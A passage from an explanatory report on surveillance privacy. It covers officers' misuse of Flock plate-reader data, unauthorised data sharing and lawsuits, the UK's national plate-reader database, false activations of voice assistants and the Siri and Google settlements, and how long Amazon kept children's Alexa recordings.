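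These counts measure exposure more than harm, because a nationwide search appears in the log of every network it covers, including those that never photographed the car. But some searches clearly conflicted with Washington's policies. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas, where nearly all abortions are illegal, ran a search that included the cameras in Prosser and Yakima and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

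Flock Safety had already admitted to part of the problem in August, in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025). The company disclosed pilot projects with two federal agencies to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, said it had "communicated poorly", and paused them. In its reply to the university, *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock said that customers had complete control over sharing and that it had removed federal agencies from national and statewide lookup months earlier. It also said it knew of no credible case in which police had used its technology to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare. This is compatible with the university's report, which says that officers in the Texas case considered charges but does not say that anyone prosecuted the woman.

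Flock also introduced a filter for states that forbid searches related to immigration or abortion. It blocks searches whose stated reason mentions either subject, so it depends on officers being candid about their purpose. Some of the Border Patrol's searches in Washington gave only "investigation" or "targeting" as the reason, and a keyword filter would probably let those through. Changing the sharing settings is more reliable. Police in Kent, Auburn and Renton did so after the UW report came out, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent Police change access to Flock cameras after UW report*.

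### Mountain View and the California lawsuits

California's plate-reader law, SB 34, has been in force since 2016. It requires operators to secure the data, publish a privacy policy and record who searches the data and why. A public agency may share plate data only with another public agency, which the state's attorney general interprets to mean a Californian agency. People harmed by a violation can sue. SB 34 does not limit how long local police may keep plate data.

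Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, had a stricter policy than the law, requiring its police chief to approve each agency's access. A police audit found that the system had not complied with that policy. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock had turned on nationwide search for the city's first camera from August to November 2024 without telling the police. Federal agencies that used the search included offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and a recreation area in Nevada. Flock had not kept records that would show whether these agencies obtained any plate data.

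The audit also found that statewide search was active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (Mountain View Voice, 2026) reported that the feature had been on since the programme began 17 months earlier. More than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 searches without the city's approval, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian body in a nearby city that was considering its own cameras. That is about 1,200 a day. These searches broke the city's policy, but probably not SB 34's sharing rule, since the agencies were Californian.

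The city's account is hard to reconcile with Flock's assurance, three months earlier, that it never shared data without a customer's knowledge or permission. It also shows that a good written policy is not enough if nobody checks it against the software's settings. The police chief turned the cameras off on 2 February 2026, and the council ended the programme later that month. The city thereby lost a tool that it said had helped with burglaries and a reported kidnapping.

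Five drivers filed a class action against Flock in Alameda County on 25 November 2026. Richards (2026), in *Flock Safety class action alleges illegal sharing of license plate data*, summarises their allegations, which no court has yet tested. The drivers say agencies outside California searched San Francisco's police data more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025. Flock says it shut off national lookup for California agencies in 2025, but the drivers allege that outside agencies still got data in other ways. For example, they allege that the California Highway Patrol searched 845 agencies' databases for ICE in April 2025.

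The drivers want a court order to stop the sharing, plus their actual damages or $2,500 per violation, whichever is more. They may struggle to show harm if they can't prove that anyone looked up their cars. Two say they have changed how they travel, including one who no longer drives to protests. Other drivers had already sued under the same law in federal court, where judges combined several cases into one. By August 2026 Flock faced 23 federal lawsuits, most of them filed that year, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*.

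### Searches for "info" and "la la la la"

Police departments also have to monitor their own officers' searches, but the reasons officers type are little help. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, the Institute for Justice obtained records of 230,000 searches over two years. For nearly a third of them, the reason given was "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed.

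Even a sensible reason is hard to check. To verify a reason such as "stolen", a supervisor would have to find the case and confirm that the plate belonged to it. At five minutes each, checking all of Norfolk's searches would take about 9,600 hours a year, the work of roughly five full-time employees. Outsiders' searches are harder to check because other agencies hold the case files.

By early August 2026 the *Washington Post* had identified at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, often to follow girlfriends and former wives. It confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The institute's database of abuses reached 279 entries that autumn, but these include misreads and wrongful stops, and five officers arrested in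 Indianapolis could account for five entries. Many entries record only that an officer searched for a non-police purpose, so the total doesn't show how many officers stalked someone.

Prosecutors in Indiana accuse a sheriff's deputy of making more than 6,000 illegal searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others. A police officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly made more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Sorting the search log by plate number would have exposed patterns like these in minutes, but often nobody had looked. In Pinellas County, Florida, newspaper reporters spotted a deputy's 300 searches for a woman he allegedly wanted to date.

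The log can also attribute a search to the wrong person. One of the Indianapolis officers allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access.

Entries in the database rose sharply after the *Post*'s investigation, probably because departments began checking their logs and reporters began asking for them, so the increase doesn't show that misuse was rising. Georgia has many entries, but it also makes misuse of plate data a specific crime, which gives prosecutors an easier charge to bring.

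Another Georgia case concerns alleged retaliation. Tyler Murkerson sued the Coweta County sheriff and two deputies in 2024 over an arrest. In a second lawsuit, filed in October 2026, he alleges that the sheriff's office searched for his car five times between May and November 2025, while the first case was pending. Each search covered more than 6,000 networks. *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the reasons for the two searches disclosed so far were "info" and "37". Murkerson found them on a website that publishes search logs obtained through public records requests.

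Nobody has proved the allegations, and the log alone can't prove a motive. Five searches in six months are also far fewer than in the stalking cases. But if the deputies had a legitimate reason, "37" doesn't help establish it. Requiring a case number would protect both drivers and honest officers.

### Flock's changes

*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) sets out the safeguards Flock announced on 13 August 2026, about a week after the *Post*'s investigation. By the end of the year, every police search must carry a case code, except emergency searches, which an administrator must review. Every police customer must also use Audit Assistance, software that flags unusual searches, and Flock plans to suspend suspicious users automatically until an administrator has reviewed their activity. Departments will be able to limit data sharing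 by offence, for example by sharing data for stolen cars but not immigration.

Officers can easily invent or borrow a case code. Audit Assistance partly addresses this by flagging officers who search for one plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious (2026). A Georgia sheriff credited the tool with exposing three deputies. Flock won't disclose the full criteria, arguing that officers could use them to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but without the criteria, outsiders can't judge how much the tool misses.

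The warning may go to the offender, because in some towns the Flock administrator is the police chief, and several chiefs are among those accused. Security Management also notes that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them. Langley told the *Post* that Flock had "found cops that abused their power". The logs can expose abuse that would otherwise leave no record, such as an officer following an ex-wife in person, but Flock had them for years before it required anyone to review them.

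The company also cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current periods, and departments can choose up to a year with approval from an elected official or governing body. Langley justifies the change by saying that over 90% of searches "without a full plate" take place within a week. That figure leaves out searches for a complete plate number, which reconstruct a known driver's movements, so it doesn't show how often detectives need older records of a particular car.

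### Britain's single database

British police forces send their reads to the National ANPR Service, and their chief officers are jointly responsible for the data under data protection law. In January 2026 the service was receiving data from 12,076 camera locations, according to *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's answer to Parliament. A year earlier, *National ANPR Service (NAS) and National ANPR Strategic Platform (NASP)* (2025) reported more than 18,000 cameras sending an average of over 90 million reads a day. The two counts are probably compatible, because one location can have a camera for each lane. Councils run other cameras to enforce traffic rules and low-emission zones.

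Britain's daily total was between 25 and 35 million reads in 2016. At 90 million a day, the 12 months of reads in its database come to about 33 billion. Flock's cameras record about 20 billion a month, which is also how many Flock would hold if every American customer kept them for 30 days. By that estimate, Britain stores around eight times as many police reads per resident as Flock does because it keeps them longer, even though Flock records more per resident each day.

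Britain's national standards control who may search the database. Officers need a policing purpose, and searching older records requires a more serious investigation and a more senior officer's approval. These rules are a less independent check than a judge's warrant, but they require more than entering "inv" as the reason for a search.

The list of bodies with access has been growing. *NASPLE v3.5* (2026), the current edition of the standards, records that the Serious Fraud Office was added in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority, the prison and probation service and the Home Office's Border Security Command followed in February 2026, and the Insolvency Service in July. These additions are public, unlike the Border Patrol's access in Washington. But a British town has no settings like those Renton changed, so residents who object have to persuade the national government.

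Britain's best-known controversies involve decisions by police forces more than misconduct by rogue officers. In 2010 police in Birmingham used counter-terrorism money to install 169 plate readers around two largely Muslim neighbourhoods, but told residents they were meant to tackle ordinary crime. The project collapsed after protests, and a review by another force's chief constable criticised the police for not properly considering whether it was lawful. In 2005 police used anti-terrorism powers to stop John Catt, an 80-year-old peace campaigner with no criminal record, after a camera flagged his car. Officers had put a marker on the car after seeing it at demonstrations. An audit for personal misuse would have caught neither case, because the officers were doing what their forces wanted.

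Several bodies share oversight. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner promotes a code of practice for cameras. In *Police use of automatic number plate recognition* (2016), an earlier camera commissioner warned that the database could "intrude hugely on individuals' privacy". The database's daily intake has roughly tripled since then, while the camera commissioner's oversight has weakened. The post was vacant from August 2024 until William Webster's appointment, according to *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*.

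The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales* attributes limited independent oversight in England and Wales to the previous government's plan to abolish the commissioner's post there. An independent advisory group on plate readers met only once between July 2021 and April 2025, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Meeting minutes for the ANPR Independent Advisory Group* (2025).

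That leaves much of the checking to the police. *National standards for compliance and audit of law enforcement ANPR* (2019) requires forces to check every six months that their local systems don't keep or pass on data improperly. In the first half of 2025, 92% of forces and other agencies audited their user accounts and 84% audited local systems holding national data, according to the *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard*. Most American departments publish nothing comparable, but the British figures don't include how many improper searches the audits found. The small number of known British stalking cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because reporters found many of the American cases in search logs, which British police don't routinely release.

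### State limits and cancelled contracts

By September 2025, 23 American states had laws on plate readers, according to SlashGear's *This US State Wants To Put A Leash On License Plate Camera*, but the limits on how long police can keep the data vary widely. New Hampshire requires police to delete most reads within three minutes, while Virginia's 2025 law allows 21 days and Georgia allows 30 months. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 60-day limit in October 2025, arguing that detectives on a cold case might not realise they needed the data until it had been deleted.

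Rules on use and sharing also differ by state. Virginia allows searches only for certain purposes, and Illinois requires police from other states to promise in writing that they won't use its data to enforce abortion or immigration laws. Washington had no such law when the university published its findings, and state senator Yasmin Trudeau introduced a bill, SB 6002, to create one.

The university's report cites research suggesting that police regularly break the laws in California, Virginia and Illinois. Software faults can also cause violations. In Bangor, Maine, cameras made by Leonardo kept data beyond the state's 21-day limit, and the company's technicians could not fix the fault, according to the Institute for Justice.

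Many cities chose to leave Flock instead, including Austin, Syracuse and Evanston, which had cancelled or suspended their contracts by October 2025. In Pflugerville, Texas, officials shut off and covered the cameras in August 2026 after a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access. Cancelling the contract ends a city's contribution to Flock's network, but Smalley (2026) reported in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* that some police departments have signed up with another vendor. Drivers gain little if the new system has the same sharing settings and nobody checks them.

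### Proposals in Congress

The best-known federal bill would not ban plate readers outright, despite its name. Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026), published on 2 October, describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from using them and cut off federal funding to state and local governments that do. A city could keep its cameras if it was willing to lose the money, which few could afford. Other members of Congress have proposed narrower limits or different exceptions:

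| Proposal in 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Ban Flock Act (Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley) | No federal use; no federal funding for governments that use plate readers; people can sue the federal government |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | Deletion after 10 days; written approval before a search; audits by supervisors; no sharing with private parties; no facial recognition |
| Flock-Off Act (Massie, Burlison) | No federal money for plate readers; federally funded ones off within 180 days, except for tolls and border security |
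| Highway bill amendment (Perry, García) | Plate readers for tolling only |
| Steube's bill | Warrants for the use of plate readers |

Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems* gives the terms of the Flock-Off Act, and TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* gives those of Steube's bill. The amendment's terms come from EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports it. The first three bills apply to every vendor, despite their names. The listed sponsors come from both parties, and Smalley reported in October that observers thought legislation had a real chance of passing, though perhaps not before the new Congress meets in 2027.

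Senator Josh Hawley's bill would also shield drivers' data from public records requests. That makes sense for photographs and locations, which a stalker could otherwise request. If it also covered search logs, it would block the kind of requests through which reporters and drivers such as Murkerson discovered many of the suspicious searches.

### Which safeguards stop which abuses

Short retention protects people best against searches into their past. With a seven-day limit, the sheriff's deputy in Tulsa could not have retrieved a month of a stranger's travel. A short limit does much less against an officer who keeps searching, because one search a week under a seven-day limit produces the same continuous record as one search a month under a 30-day limit. New Hampshire's three-minute limit would stop both, but detectives would lose nearly all the historical searches that make the cameras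 useful after a crime. A week or two seems a better compromise if police can preserve specific records for an open case, as Flock's Evidence Mode allows. Police would mainly lose records relevant to crimes reported late and to series of crimes that detectives connect only after several weeks.

Keeping records local, with no automatic sharing, is the strongest protection against searches by distant and federal agencies. It would not stop a deputy from searching his own county's cameras for his wife, though he would lose track of her when she left the county. Investigators would have to contact other departments when a suspect crossed a boundary, which could delay a kidnapping investigation by hours. A department could shorten the delay by approving requests for named cases and opening its data immediately in emergencies. A federal agent could still ask a friendly local officer to run a search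 as a favour, so approval would have to cover the purpose of the search as well as the person running it.

Audits work best against repeated personal searches, and they need not take much work. An outside auditor could compare a random 1% of a department's searches with its case files, which in Norfolk would be about three a day. An officer who made 300 improper searches would then have a 95% chance of having at least one selected (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For someone who made five, as Murkerson alleges, the chance would be only about 5%. The auditor could improve those odds by checking every search for certain people, such as anyone suing the department. Investigators would only have to enter a genuine case number and answer occasional questions.

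A warrant is the only one of these safeguards that requires an independent person to approve the search beforehand. No judge would knowingly let an officer track an ex-girlfriend, and requiring evidence of a crime for a warrant would also rule out routine civil immigration searches. But an officer willing to break the rules could still search without a warrant unless the software blocked searches that lacked a valid warrant number.

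Warrants also burden investigators the most. Norfolk's police made about 315 searches a day, far more than judges could review, and detectives often search early, before they have probable cause. Requiring warrants only for searches that cover more than a day or so would let police search without one in the first hours of an investigation. They would still have to justify the longer searches, which reveal the most about a driver's life. Short searches would still need audits, because a stalker could repeat them every day.

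## Siri: recordings made when nobody called the assistant

A police plate reader records every car that passes, so most privacy disputes about it concern who can search the records. A voice assistant should record only after somebody says its wake word. When it mistakes another sound for the wake word, it records people who didn't call it and may not notice. Apple and Google have agreed to pay a total of $163 million to settle lawsuits over these false activations, though both deny wrongdoing.

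### From sound to recording

Until an assistant detects its wake word, it keeps overwriting the sound it picks up. The detection network has to be small because it runs all day on a modest chip. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The network for the wake word "Computer" took up less than two megabytes, but detection still used about half of the processor's time.

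The Echo's scores ran from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.57 woke the speaker. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the speaker did not light up or send audio. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call, presumably because its own sound made the wake word harder to detect. The lower threshold also makes false activations more likely.

A larger network then checks the sounds that pass the first test. On an iPhone, a low-power chip runs the small network and wakes the main processor to run the larger one. The Echo's larger network was on Amazon's servers, so the speaker had to send audio out of the house to have it checked. The speaker turned on its light and began uploading, starting with the half-second before the supposed wake word. If the servers found no wake word, they stopped the upload within a second or two. If they also detected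 one by mistake, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. Schönherr and colleagues found that all the major manufacturers, including Apple, used a server check of this kind.

The small network can use a low threshold because a larger one checks the sounds it flags. Suppose the small network flags 20 sounds a day that merely resemble the wake word, and the larger one rejects 19 of them. The household gets one full false activation a day instead of 20, and the larger network runs only occasionally. If the small network worked alone, it would need a threshold so high that it would miss many genuine requests.

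Even a very low error rate produces a lot of recordings. If 100 million devices each activate by mistake once every ten days, they make 10 million unintended recordings a day. Each owner would be recorded about three times a month and might not notice.

### Counting false activations

Two research teams measured accidental activations by playing recorded speech to smart speakers for days. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, used 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows, including *The Office* and *Narcos*. They put seven speakers in an insulated cabinet and played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded the lights that show when a speaker is active. The researchers counted an activation as false if the wake word did not appear in the subtitles around that time.

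In the American tests, a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had 54 distinct false activations, an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. These totals combine both rounds, so each speaker averaged at most about 0.4 false activations per hour of dialogue. The paper's more prominent figure, up to 0.95 an hour, must therefore describe only part of the material, probably a single show. A household that plays four hours of television dialogue a day could expect at most one or two false activations in that time. Most false activations in the tests were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, enough to capture a few sentences.

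News reports often gave a higher figure, up to 19 a day. This came from preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues replaced in July 2020 after improving their analysis.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors taped over the indicator lights. For the English-language tests, they used 13 samples of 24 hours each, from television shows, newscasts and recordings made for speech research. When a speaker lit up, they replayed the passage ten times to confirm that it could wake the speaker again. Two reviewers then discarded any case where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

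| Wake word | False activations in 13 days of audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 |
| Alexa | 99 |
| Computer | 77 |
| Amazon | 57 |
| Echo | 43 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 |
| Hey Siri | 8 |

The HomePod had the fewest false activations of the English-language speakers in this test, at one per 39 hours of audio, but was among the worst in the study by Dubois and colleagues, at up to one per 2.6 hours. Different counting rules explain some of the gap. Most of the false activations that Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of their repeated tests, so replaying them might not have confirmed them. They also counted "Siri" without "Hey" as a false activation. The speakers heard different programmes too, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributed. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a speaker.

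Many of the mistakes involved phrases that sound like the wake words. "A city" woke Siri, "OK, cool" woke Google Assistant, and "a lesson" woke Alexa. A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa, but six hours of recorded background noise didn't wake any of the assistants.

Schönherr and colleagues also searched for such phrases systematically, using a pronouncing dictionary and *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of sounds one must add, remove or replace to turn one phrase into another. If someone pronounces "a" like the name of the letter, dropping the *h* from "Hey Siri" and replacing the *r* with a *t* gives "a city", a distance of two. The researchers got better predictions by weighting each change, since some sounds are easier to confuse than others. They had a synthetic voice read the most promising phrases and found false activations on every smart speaker they tested.

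For most wake words, the server check rejected roughly half of these false activations. Microsoft's check rejected all but 8 of Cortana's 197, so Cortana's speaker seldom went on to make a long recording, even though it woke most often.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of speakers sold in 2025 or 2026, so these counts describe the devices and software of 2019 and 2020. Newer research on related questions includes *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), which uses a dataset of 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant. Human annotators labelled 1,309 of them (36%) unintentional. That share applies only to the test set and can't be used to estimate how often the assistant wakes by mistake in people's homes.

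In another recent experiment, described in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini judge for itself whether people were talking to it. It answered 298 of 299 genuine requests, but it also responded to 81% of the speech meant for someone else, which came to about 517 false activations an hour, or one every seven seconds. The paper calls detecting requests with a wake word "effectively solved" and finds that most remaining errors involve follow-up questions without one. Companies that drop the wake word to make conversation more natural could therefore bring back frequent false activations.

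### The people who listened to Siri

On 26 July 2019 the *Guardian* published an anonymous worker's account of how contractors for Apple listened to Siri recordings. According to Silicon Republic, the worker said people had often triggered the recordings by accident, and contractors had overheard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. According to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019), the contractors heard less than 1% of daily activations, often for only a few seconds. Some recordings came with the user's location or contacts. Hundreds of contractors did this work, according to Bloomberg News' *Apple apologizes over Siri privacy, will no longer retain audio recordings* (2019).

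Apple called the work grading. Graders judged whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had recognised the request correctly, and whether it had responded well. The first task inevitably exposed them to private conversations, because engineers need labelled examples of false activations to train a network to avoid them, and somebody has to listen to the recordings to label them.

Apple suspended grading within about a week, as Consumer Reports (2019) reported on 2 August. It apologised on 28 August in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (Apple, 2019), where it said that graders had reviewed less than 0.2% of requests. That is compatible with the earlier figure of less than 1% of activations, and either share could amount to many recordings. If graders had reviewed 0.2% of the 10 million daily false activations in the earlier example, they would have heard 20,000 a day.

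Before resuming the programme, Apple promised to stop keeping audio by default and to use recordings only from people who opted in. Only Apple's own employees would listen to the recordings, and they would try to delete anything Siri had recorded by accident. The opt-in rule was the most important change, because people who never looked at their settings would no longer have strangers listening to them. However, Apple said it would continue to use computer-generated transcripts from everyone.

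In October 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation into Siri recordings after a complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The complaint drew on the account of Thomas Le Bonniec, who had worked on the recordings for an Apple contractor in Ireland in 2019. Prosecutors can examine questions that the American lawsuit left unresolved, but the investigation does not establish that Apple broke French law.

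### Two settlements and no verdict

The first version of that lawsuit, *Lopez v. Apple*, was filed in a federal court in California on 7 August 2019, 12 days after the *Guardian*'s report. According to the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the court dismissed an amended version in February 2021 but let part of the next one proceed that September. On 31 December 2024, the two sides agreed to settle for $95 million. Apple denied all wrongdoing and liability.

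To claim a share, owners had to state under oath that Siri had activated unintentionally at least once during a private conversation. They could claim up to $20 per device, for up to five devices. They did not have to produce a recording, and few could have. Schönherr and colleagues had found that Apple, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, gave users no access to their stored audio.

Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed the amended order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) on 22 September 2025. Lowey Dannenberg, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives the approval date as 16 October in *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. Payments went out in January 2026, according to Levine's *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026).

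The settlement could pay up to $20 per device only because most eligible people did not claim. Its administrator expected 3–5% of eligible people to file a claim, PPC Land reported. If 50 million people were eligible, dividing the $95 million equally would have given each of them $1.90 before legal fees and other costs.

Google faced a similar lawsuit from July 2019. The parties filed the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) on 23 January 2026. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the terms and states that Google denied the allegations. Rijo (2026) quotes the order approving the settlement and gives the expected payments in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*.

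| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period covered | 17 September 2014 to 31 December 2024 | 18 May 2016 to 19 March 2026 |
| Who could claim | Owners who swore that Siri had activated by mistake during a private conversation | Buyers of Google-made devices, and people recorded through false activations or whose recordings went to outside reviewers |
| Payment | Up to $20 per device, for up to five devices | About $18 to $56 for buyers; about $2 to $10 for people recorded |
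| Final approval | 22 September 2025 | 13 October 2026 |

About 1.49 million people claimed from Google's settlement. The lawyers received about $22.7 million, a third of the fund, plus $1 million in costs.

The Google payments favour people who bought a device over people who were recorded by one. A claim earns four points for each device, up to three devices, and one point for a recording. A parent who bought one speaker will receive four times as much as a teenager in the same home whose private conversation it recorded. This is a poor measure of harm, but it reflects the strength of the legal claims. Before the settlement, the judge allowed buyers to sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition but refused to certify a group of users whom Google Assistant had recorded through false activations.

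The Siri agreement also required Apple to confirm that it had deleted individual recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining how people opt in to sharing audio. It did not require Apple to reduce false activations or measure how often they happen, so the public still doesn't know the rate for either company's assistant, although both cases lasted more than five years.

### Do assistants eavesdrop to target advertisements?

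Two of the people who sued Apple said they got ads for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them near their devices, and another reported ads for a surgical treatment after discussing it with a doctor (iClarified, 2025). Google users made similar complaints about ads that followed false activations (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Neither court decided whether these allegations were true. The settlements don't support them either, because people could claim money without saying anything about advertising.

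If speakers constantly uploaded conversations, researchers should have been able to detect it. Dubois and colleagues found that the speakers' indicator lights agreed with Amazon's and Google's own activation logs at least 96% of the time. In four cases a speaker lit up without a log entry, and network traffic suggested that it had sent audio in three of them. The researchers considered such cases too rare to make secret recording a significant risk, and they found no sign of hidden wake words, such as product names.

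Schönherr and colleagues decrypted the Echo's traffic and found that it sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested that the other assistants did the same, except for a Xiaomi speaker that appeared to upload sounds resembling its wake word with its light off.

The evidence is weaker for Apple's HomePod. Apple offered no activation log to check. Dubois and colleagues also could not reliably detect audio uploads from the amount of data the speaker sent, because its background traffic was sometimes heavier than its traffic during a request.

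A company could still use accidental recordings for advertising without uploading everything, and outsiders can't observe what happens on its servers. But these recordings capture too little speech to explain many of the stories. In the test where it did worse, the HomePod had at most 0.38 false activations an hour. If each had lasted ten seconds, longer than most did, it would have recorded less than four seconds per hour of conversation, or about 0.1%. One mention of Olive Garden would have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being recorded.

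Apple says in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that it has never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or made it available for advertising. The company is defending itself, but no public evidence contradicts its claim.

Coincidence can explain many striking examples of people seeing ads for things they have talked about. Suppose 100 million people each mention a product every day, and one in 10,000 of them happens to see an ad for it that day. Then 10,000 people a day would have a convincing story about eavesdropping. Advertisers can also learn what people want more easily from their searches, purchases and location. Someone who discusses a surgical treatment with a doctor may well have looked it up online first.

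The tests did find one practice that could help a company build a profile without recording a conversation. To stop commercials from waking the Echo, Amazon stored about 50 audio fingerprints on each speaker, mostly of its own current ads. The Echo also regularly uploaded a list of those it had matched. Schönherr and colleagues warned that Amazon could use these lists to work out what a household watched, though they found no evidence that it did.

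These findings make it very unlikely that the tested speakers were constantly recording in secret. But they apply to smart speakers from about 2020, not to every app with access to a phone's microphone.

### What on-device processing fixes

Processing speech on the device is the most direct way to keep accidental recordings away from strangers. Apple says that iPhones with an A12 chip, introduced in 2018, or a later chip can do this for Siri requests in several languages, unless the user chooses to share the audio. If Siri then wakes by mistake during a medical appointment, the audio stays on the phone, so no contractor can listen to it.

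This does not stop Siri from responding to words that nobody meant for it, perhaps by calling a person whose name came up in conversation. The phone may also have to contact a server, for example to look up a sports result. For requests that require larger AI models, Apple uses a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system does not store the user's data or let Apple see it.

Apple protects text less than audio. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, says that Apple doesn't store audio unless the user opts in, but it does store transcripts of interactions with Siri. It may keep them for up to two years, review some of them, and keep the reviewed ones longer. A false activation that a contractor might have heard in 2019 could therefore reach a reviewer as text today. Apple links transcripts to a random identifier, not to the user's account, and changes the identifier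 several times an hour. This makes it harder to connect one transcript with another, but it doesn't hide a name or address that someone said aloud.

In June 2026, Apple announced a rebuilt Siri that combines Apple's models with Google's Gemini, according to RTL's *Siri AI, iOS 27, Apple Intelligence* (2026). The privacy statements above predate it and may not fully describe how the new version handles data.

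Software on the device can also prevent some unwanted responses. The system in *Not All Speech Is Intent* checks the transcript after the assistant wakes and cancels the response if the speech seems meant for someone else. It typically adds less than 60 milliseconds and learns from the user's later behaviour without sending data off the device. This would stop accidental phone calls, but only after the assistant had captured and transcribed the speech. It could also make false activations harder to notice, because people often find out that an assistant was listening from an unexpected reply.

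Users can reduce false activations themselves, but doing so makes the assistant less convenient. Google introduced a setting in 2020 that makes its assistant less sensitive to the wake word, though it will probably also miss more genuine requests. iPhone owners can turn off voice activation and press a button to call Siri instead. That prevents false activations caused by misheard speech, but it works poorly for people who are driving or can't easily use their hands.

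## Alexa: what happens to recordings and voiceprints

Unlike the people Siri recorded by mistake, someone who asks Alexa for a song wants it to listen, but may not expect Amazon to keep the recording for years. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of what children had said after their parents had deleted the recordings.

### What one request leaves behind

Amazon's Echo speakers save a request as an audio file and a text file, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), which opened the government's case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection agency. Amazon uses both files to answer the request and to improve Alexa for everyone. If a child with an Alexa profile makes the request, Amazon links the files to that profile, which contains the child's name, birth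 date and gender.

Amazon also logs what each request led to, such as the song Alexa played or the app it opened. This log can reveal personal information even without a recording, for example by showing that someone opens an app about pregnancy every morning.

Outside developers make most Alexa apps, which Amazon calls skills. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, installed 450 of them and watched where the speakers sent data. The speakers contacted Amazon when running 446 of the skills, and also contacted third parties, including advertising and tracking companies, when running 31. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see its destination but not its content. Amazon interprets the speech and gives the developer keywords from the transcript, not the audio.

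The government said in its complaint that 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them did not need this access for their jobs. Many did not work on Alexa products.

### Deleted recordings, surviving transcripts

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, to delete the data if the parent asks, and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles when the Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf on 31 May 2023.

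Amazon told parents they could delete their children's recordings at any time. Until mid-2019, according to the complaint, pressing "delete recording" removed the audio but left a transcript in other databases, where Amazon could still use it to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, so parents had good reason to think both files were gone. The same thing happened when adults deleted their own recordings.

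In a video by child privacy advocates, a child told an Echo Dot Kids Edition to remember her walnut allergy, and an adult then tried to delete everything she had said. When the child asked what Alexa remembered, it still mentioned the allergy, Courthouse News reported. Amazon said at the time that the device complied with COPPA.

The government also objected that Amazon kept recordings forever unless someone asked it to delete them, even if a child had not used the speaker for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information, Amazon let customers choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but keeping recordings forever remained the default.

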